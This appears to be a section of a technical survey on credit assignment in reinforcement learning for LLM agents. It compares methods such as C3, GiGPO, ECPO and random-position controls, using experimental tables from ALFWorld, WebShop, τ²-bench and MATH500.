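In the training experiments, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor uses it to solve a mathematics problem. C3 samples two plans and four solutions from each plan. If three of the first plan's solutions are correct and only one of the second's is, the first plan gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50 and the second gets −0.50. C3 compares each solution only with the others from the same plan, so under the first plan a correct solution gets 1 − ⅔ = +⅓ and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1. C3 can therefore reward a good plan even when the Actor fails to carry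 it out.

Removing the Reasoner's message, so that the Actor receives an empty plan, measures the value of having some plan rather than none, not whether this plan was better than another the Reasoner might have written. The Actor may also behave in ways that it never would in an ordinary run.

C3's estimates are unbiased if the recorded text contains everything that affects the rest of the run, or if anything random that it omits can be drawn again with the right probabilities. Chen, Sun and colleagues call such credit "exact", but it still has sampling noise. With *n* alternatives and *B* continuations spread evenly among them, the variance from the continuations is

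σ² · *n*² / (*B* · (*n* − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. Four alternatives with four continuations each give σ² / 3. The formula doesn't include the number of agents, and the measured noise was within 10% of its prediction for teams with 2 to 10 decision points.

This doesn't mean that credit works equally well in larger teams. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations of the first message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order:

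| Team | Agreement between halves (rank correlation) |
|---|---|
| 2 agents in a chain | 0.64 |
| 3 agents in a chain | 0.16 |
| 5 agents in a chain | 0.15 |
| 10 agents in a chain | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the first agent's choice of message barely affected the final reward. The variance between the alternatives' true values was 0.003, compared with 0.077 in the two-agent chain. With variance that low, each half would need roughly 100 continuations per alternative, instead of 2, to match the two-agent chain's reliability.

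For the two-agent team, four continuations per alternative were enough for a useful ranking. The rank correlation between these rankings and those from a separate set of 16 continuations was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate sets of 16. A critic trained on C3's data reached only 0.29, although it needed no new continuations at the points it scored.

C3 also trained this team better than two other methods. With a limit of 512 tokens per response, the team solved 82.8% of MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, after training with C3. It solved 74.5% with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, and 69.3% with MAPPO, which uses a critic. These are averages over five training seeds. C3 can reuse a plan for several solutions, so its eight runs need 10 messages instead of 16.

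The advantage was smaller in a second experiment with a 2,048-token limit. Over four benchmarks, C3 improved the starting model by 2.26 points and MAPPO by 1.17, with one training run per method. Some of the benchmarks were different, but the result suggests that some of C3's large gain on MATH500 came from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

Chen, Sun and colleagues trained only this two-agent mathematics team, whose agents communicate entirely through recorded text. In a team that edits files, C3 would also have to restore the files.

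## Do credit scores find the steps that matter, and does concentrating credit on them help?

An agent can improve after training on step scores even if the scores picked out the wrong steps. Scoring often involves extra runs, a stronger judge or a different amount of credit, any of which could produce the gain. To check whether the choice of steps mattered, researchers can compare the scores with the steps' effects measured by replay, or train a second agent with a random-position control, which picks steps at random and keeps everything else the same.

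In the failed coding run, for example, a method might put all the blame on step 6. The control would put the same amount of blame on a step drawn at random from the eight. If both agents improve equally, the gain didn't come from identifying step 6.

### Measuring the same steps twice

Heady Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, compared scores with replay. (The survey cited throughout is by a different Zhang.) The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, played ALFWorld, the text game with household tasks. The audit took four steps from each of 43 runs, 172 steps in all, and compared the agent's original action at each step with four alternatives from the same policy:

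credit = success rate after the original action − average success rate after the four alternatives

Each of the five actions got 16 continuations, and the whole measurement was repeated to produce a second, independent set of results. The total was 2 × 172 × 5 × 16 = 27,520 continuations, which took about 28 hours on an A100 GPU.

Comparing the two banks shows how reproducible replay is. The Pearson correlation between them, which measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, was 0.736. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values, was 0.330. The two correlations probably differ because most steps had little effect. A few large effects that appear in both banks raise the Pearson correlation, but the order of the many nearly equal steps is mostly chance, which lowers the Spearman correlation.

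Even with 16 continuations per action, the second bank showed a statistically clear effect at only 3 of the 172 steps, and the first bank at only 1. Among pairs of steps from the same run, both banks gave the same step the higher credit in 103 of the 150 where neither bank had a tie (69%, compared with 50% by chance). Replay at this scale can detect some large effects, but it can't reliably rank all the steps of a run.

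### Do the scores agree with replay?

An earlier part of the audit covers 1,768 steps with only three continuations per action. It tested two kinds of score: ratings from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and the hindsight likelihoods that HCAPO uses. For each run, the audit calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured credit, then took the median over the runs:

| Score | Median correlation | 95% interval | Runs | p-value against shuffled scores |
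|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.114 | 0.027 to 0.168 | 32 | 0.0024 |
| Hindsight likelihood | 0.019 | −0.109 to 0.081 | 37 | 0.31 |

The judge's scores therefore agree weakly with replay, but the audit didn't establish agreement for hindsight likelihood. The audit also didn't test the difference between the two, so it doesn't prove that the judge is better. The judge's agreement could also reflect something simple, such as the type of action or how late in the run it came.

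Noisy measurement probably explains some of the weakness. If all three continuations fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 0.63, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. At the 172 steps that Heady Zhang remeasured, the old credit had a Spearman correlation of only 0.063 with the second bank. Even a perfect score would have agreed poorly with measurements this noisy.

The second bank is inconclusive because many runs had too many ties to calculate a correlation. The judge's median rose to 0.775, but this covers only 13 runs and its interval extends down to zero. The median for hindsight likelihood was 0.200 over 23 runs, with an interval from −0.316 to 0.600.

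The first version of the paper went further and concluded that none of the tested scores identified the steps that mattered better than chance. Its main test compared each score with one shuffled copy, and a score counted as no better than chance if the two confidence intervals overlapped. The judge's interval overlapped its shuffled copy's, which ran from −0.049 to 0.117, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real.

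The current version compares the judge with random shuffles in two ways. The judge's lead over the one shuffled copy is 0.026, which could be due to chance. The p-value in the table comes from 10,000 new shuffles, which show how large a correlation random assignment would usually produce. The judge can pass this test without clearly beating one particular shuffle, so the two results are consistent.

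The first version also called a step pivotal if its measured credit was nonzero. That made 540 of the 1,768 steps pivotal, but only 24 had a statistically clear effect. The paper found that low policy confidence identified pivotal steps no better than chance, since the 13.1% of steps where the policy was least confident contained 11.9% of the pivotal ones. However, the labels were so noisy that even a useful signal could have produced this result.

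Another early result helps explain the hindsight scores, which closely followed the probability that the policy already gave to the action (median correlation 0.75). In one run, the agent kept trying to take a cloth from a toilet after the game had replied that nothing happened. The scoring model gave three of these repetitions a probability above 0.9999. This fits the earlier point that HCAPO's estimate tends to favour routine actions.

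### Restarting where a score points

A score that ranks steps poorly might still find a good place to restart. Heady Zhang tested this on the 30 of the 43 runs that failed. Each method chose one of the four measured steps, and the test took the alternative action that had done best there in the first bank and measured how often it succeeded in the second. Using a separate bank keeps an alternative that was merely lucky in the first from carrying that advantage over.

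| Step chosen by | Success, original action repeated | Success, chosen alternative | Gain, in points | Lead over random step, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.75% | 6.88% | 3.13 (−1.7 to 11.7) | – |
| Lowest policy confidence | 1.67% | 10.21% | 8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest hindsight score | 1.67% | 10.21% | 8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest judge score | 5.42% | 10.42% | 5.00 (−0.2 to 13.5) | 3.54 (0.0 to 9.0) |

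In the last two columns, the gain compares changing the action at the chosen step with repeating it, and the lead compares the step chosen by the score with one chosen at random. Changing the action helped at steps with low confidence or low hindsight scores, but those steps could be anywhere from slightly worse to substantially better than random ones.

A later analysis by Heady Zhang splits the gain of 8.54 points into three parts:

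- **3.75 points** come from changing the action at a typical step. This is the average gain over all four positions.
- **2.34 points** come from the position, because the alternatives succeeded more often there than at an average position.
- **2.45 points** come from the comparison itself. Repeating the original action succeeded less often than usual at the chosen steps, which makes the gain look larger without making the restarted agent more successful.

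Only the 2.34 points measure how much better the chosen positions were for a restart, and their interval also includes zero. The confidence and hindsight methods chose the same step in 23 of the 30 runs, so their rows are not independent confirmations.

Testing alternative actions had a clearer benefit. At the low-confidence steps, the alternative that did best in the first bank succeeded 5.9 points more often in the second than the average alternative (interval 0.5 to 13.4). This gives a developer with a limited budget a reason to try several actions at one step before working on a better way to choose the step.

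A small training experiment was also inconclusive. One agent trained with hindsight scores, another with scores computed without hindsight, and a third with final rewards only. On 128 test tasks, the first agent was 1.6 points ahead of the second after three updates and 1.6 points behind it after six. None of the three did better after six updates than before training.

In the first version's larger training experiment, the software dropped steps with zero credit, so methods that gave many zeros also trained less. The number of optimiser steps per round ranged from 8 to 112. This problem can affect any comparison of credit methods, because an apparent difference between two methods may come only from the amount of training.

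### Spreading the same reward over more steps

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether concentrating credit helps. They used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves customers and changes orders in a database. For each random seed, Qwen3-14B completed one batch of 48 runs. Copies of the model then trained on this batch for one policy update, so they differed only in how they used the results.

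Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item. The agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and finally write the exchange to the database. If a successful run has six tool calls and an advantage of +0.6, the three ways of assigning credit are:

| Credit | Calls 1 to 5 | Call 6, which writes the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Even | +0.6 each | +0.6 |
| On progress | 0 | +0.6 |
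| On a random step | +0.6 for one of the six calls | 0 for all others |

Progress here means that more fields of the database have their correct final values. In 98% of the runs, one step received all the progress credit, namely the last write. The main results are averages over five seeds, except that the random-step result uses four:

| Training | Correct database changes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
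| None | 52.2% | 36.7% |
| Reward of 0 or 1, even credit | 48.4% | 35.1% |
| Graded reward, even credit | 56.3% | 40.3% |
| Graded reward, credit on progress | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| Graded reward, credit on random steps | 51.3% | – |

The graded reward measures how much of the database is correct at the end. Spreading it evenly across steps improved the agent, but concentrating it on steps that made progress left the agent slightly worse than no training. Concentrating it on random steps worked about as well as concentrating it on progress steps. On the four seeds the two methods share, the random-step agent scored 1.4 points higher, with an interval from −7 to +10, so using information about where progress occurred had no detectable benefit.

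Zhou and colleagues explain this by comparing the number of steps the verifier exposes with the number success requires. Success took 5 to 8 tool calls, but the verifier usually exposed only the final write, so the ratio is between 1/8 and 1/5, or about 0.15. The lookups leave the database unchanged, so a verifier that checks only the database can't credit them, even though the agent needed the order and product numbers they returned to write the exchange.

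They then varied this ratio in a simulation with 12 choices per run. A necessary choice counted only if all earlier necessary choices were correct. Concentrated credit did worse than even credit until the verifier exposed about four-fifths of the necessary steps:

| Share of necessary steps exposed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated minus even credit | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.27 | −0.11 | +0.36 |

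In the simulation, the crossover was at 0.81, and it stayed between 0.75 and 0.91 for chains of 4 to 10 necessary steps. No experiment with a real agent has confirmed this. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's verifier extra labels to expose more steps, concentrated credit still did no better than even credit. Developers therefore cannot use 0.8 as a threshold for their own agents.

### Narrow credit or simply less credit?

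The result held on a second benchmark, BFCL V3, where agents call functions over several rounds. Its checker inspects the state after each round and exposes about two of the five or six necessary calls, a ratio of 0.4. Over eight seeds with Qwen3-8B, concentrating credit on the exposed steps lowered success by 3.6 points compared with spreading it evenly, and concentrating it on random steps lowered success by 3.4 points. ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-using model from the Llama family, showed a similar loss of 4.8 points over 32 seeds (interval 3.3 to 6.3).

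These comparisons change the total amount of credit as well as its position. In the exchange example, even credit adds up to 3.6 over the run, while credit on one step adds up to 0.6. Zhou and colleagues capped the size of each update to compensate, but a further experiment shows that the total still mattered. It trained ToolACE-2-8B with 20 seeds and gave most versions the same total:

| Steps that receive credit | Difference from the same total spread over all steps |
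|---|---|
| One step | −4.8 points |
| Steps the checker exposes, about 3 | −1.7 points |
| Random steps, the same number | −0.3 points |
| All tool calls, about 5 or 6 | +1.0 point |
| All steps, with the usual larger total | +3.3 points |

Putting all the credit on one step clearly hurts. The gap between crediting only the exposed steps and ordinary even credit is 5.0 points, but 3.3 of these come from the smaller total credit, and the remaining 1.7 are not statistically significant. Spreading credit more widely still seems to help somewhat, because crediting all tool calls did 2.7 points better than crediting only the exposed ones, a clear difference.

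Unequal credit isn't necessarily harmful. Another test gave each step credit in proportion to the progress made from that step onward, so the early lookups shared in the credit for the final write. With the same total credit, this method scored 2.5 points higher than even credit over five seeds, but the interval runs from −1.9 to 6.9, so the lead may be chance.

### What the coverage result doesn't test

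All these training comparisons on real models use a single update. This keeps the data identical, but it can't show what happens over hundreds of updates, where agents collect new runs and credit errors may cancel or build up. The effect also requires a reasonably capable agent. With Qwen3-4B, which completed the necessary chain in only 24% of its runs, there was no difference between the ways of assigning credit.

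A more basic limit is that moving credit between steps adds no evidence about what a step did. The progress signal finds the step where the database changed, which may not be the step where the chance of success changed most. If the signal is a poor guide to the decisive step, the fact that random steps did as well doesn't show that they would match a better guide. Zhou and colleagues also tried crediting lookups known to be relevant and saw no robust benefit over other choices, but that test used only four seeds, and its agents were trained and evaluated in separate sessions.

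They also did not test credit from executed branches, which provide new results. CRR and PROVER also keep the ordinary credit for steps they don't test, so both would still credit the lookups in the exchange example. CSO trains only on critical steps, but each of its pairs includes an alternative that led to success.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* is therefore good evidence against moving a fixed reward onto the one step a verifier happens to check, but weak evidence against measuring the effect of a few steps and adding that information to ordinary training.

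### Which methods have a random-position control?

Many papers compare a selective method only with GRPO or another complete method. CRR's 5-point gain over GRPO on SWE-Bench Verified, for example, shows that the whole procedure helped, but not how much of the gain came from the choice of steps and how much from the branches themselves. In CSO, the judge's choice of steps explained little of the gain on GAIA.

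CARL and PROVER have the most relevant controls because both also tried random positions for their branches or continuations, and both did better with the positions they chose. CARL beat its random version by 2.2 points, but that version scored 0.8 points below GRPO, so CARL improved on ordinary training by only 1.4 points.

The same caution applies to *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where GACA beat a version with shuffled scores by 8.4 points on ALFWorld. A constant weight of 0.75, almost exactly GACA's average, reached 92.4%, which was 4.5 points below GACA and 3.9 points above the shuffled version. Nearly half of the gap therefore arose because random weights did worse than equal ones. Every step also kept some credit, so the test provides little evidence about training on only a few steps.

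*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses another control to test whether any kind of step credit is enough. It replaced a decision model's scores with a simple rule that gave 0 to any step that was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 to any other step. On ALFWorld, the rule helped at update 10, but performance later fell below that of plain GRPO as the agent spent more steps on idle actions such as checking its inventory. With the decision model's scores, idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

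So it mattered what the scores measured, although each version was trained only once. The rule also isn't a neutral control, because the agent could learn to exploit it. Random scores would have been more neutral, since they would not have rewarded any particular habit.

On WebShop, the simulated online shop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the decision model scored its purchases low and its searches high. When every step was compared with the same baseline, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it can't complete the task without buying something. Comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches fixed this.

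*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) rewards steps in failed runs that match a reference. Each part of the reference can be matched only a limited number of times, and processing the failed steps in chronological order used up many matches on routine early steps. Letting all steps compete for the matches instead raised success on ALFWorld by 3.3 points, averaged over three seeds. This shows that the order of matching matters, but without a random control, it doesn't show that the matched steps were better than random ones.

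A fair random-position control should select the same number of steps as the method being tested, assign the same total credit and use the same budget for branches. It should also match the type of action where possible. If a method for coding agents mostly selects edits and the control mostly selects file reads, the comparison may show only that edits matter more than reads. The comparison should also include ordinary training with the same budget, because a method can beat a harmful control without improving the agent.

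### Precise credit from too few runs

A method can focus on the right step and still give it the wrong credit. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in GiGPO, which compares actions that different runs took in the same state. Suppose eight runs pass through a state. Seven take action A, and six of them succeed. The eighth takes action B and succeeds.

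The average return is 7/8. After GiGPO divides by the standard deviation, action B gets an advantage of +0.38. Action A gets +0.38 in each successful run but −2.65 in the failed one, which averages to −0.05. Training therefore favours B, although one success is very little evidence of how good B is. Lopsided states like this one rose from 9% to 28% of the repeated states during training, because the agent increasingly settled on one action and tried others only occasionally.

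The remedy, called ECPO, first moves the estimate for each action towards the average of the state. An action with *n* observations gets

estimate = (*n* · average return of the action + 2 · average return in the state) / (*n* + 2)

The estimate is (1 + 1.75) / 3 = 0.917 for B and (6 + 1.75) / 9 = 0.861 for A, so B still looks better. ECPO then divides by the spread of these estimates, which turns the small difference back into advantages of +1.34 and −0.45.

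The second part of the method has a much larger effect in this example. It multiplies the advantages by a weight that is nearly the same as AdaStep's coefficient, with a further reduction for small groups. Here the weight is about 0.02, so B receives only +0.03. In the experiments, however, some states had a minimum weight of 0.5. If this state were one of them, B would receive +0.67, more than under GiGPO.

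Replacing GiGPO with ECPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. Either part of ECPO alone raised the smaller model's ALFWorld success rate by about 2 points.

These gains are consistent with GiGPO giving lucky actions too much credit. But the main ablations don't test reducing step-level credit by the same amount in randomly chosen states, so some of the improvement could come from relying less on step-level credit overall rather than from identifying where it was unreliable.

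### What research papers and developers disclose

Missing controls and uncertain gains are common in this literature. For the survey on credit assignment, Zhang examined what 42 papers reported about their experiments:

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with matched whole-run credit | 40 |
| Test with the credit method removed or changed | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
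| Numerical cost of the credit method | 21 |
| Uncertainty from repeated training | 10 |
| Uncertainty from repeated evaluation only | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Almost all the papers compare their method with a baseline, but fewer than half use the same model, data and budget for both. Only 10 repeat training to measure how much the results vary.

The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. The audit also does not record whether a paper used random-position controls. A paper can meet the ablation requirement by removing its step scores entirely, even if random scores would have worked equally well.

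These studies also don't show how developers of large open-weight agent models assign credit in their own training. The models trained in CARL, PROVER, CSO, CRR and this section's experiments have at most 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.1 concerns a much larger model, but it describes a training bug, not a deliberate way of crediting steps. We can't tell from small models whether the same methods would help a much stronger agent, which may make fewer obvious mistakes and recover from more of them.
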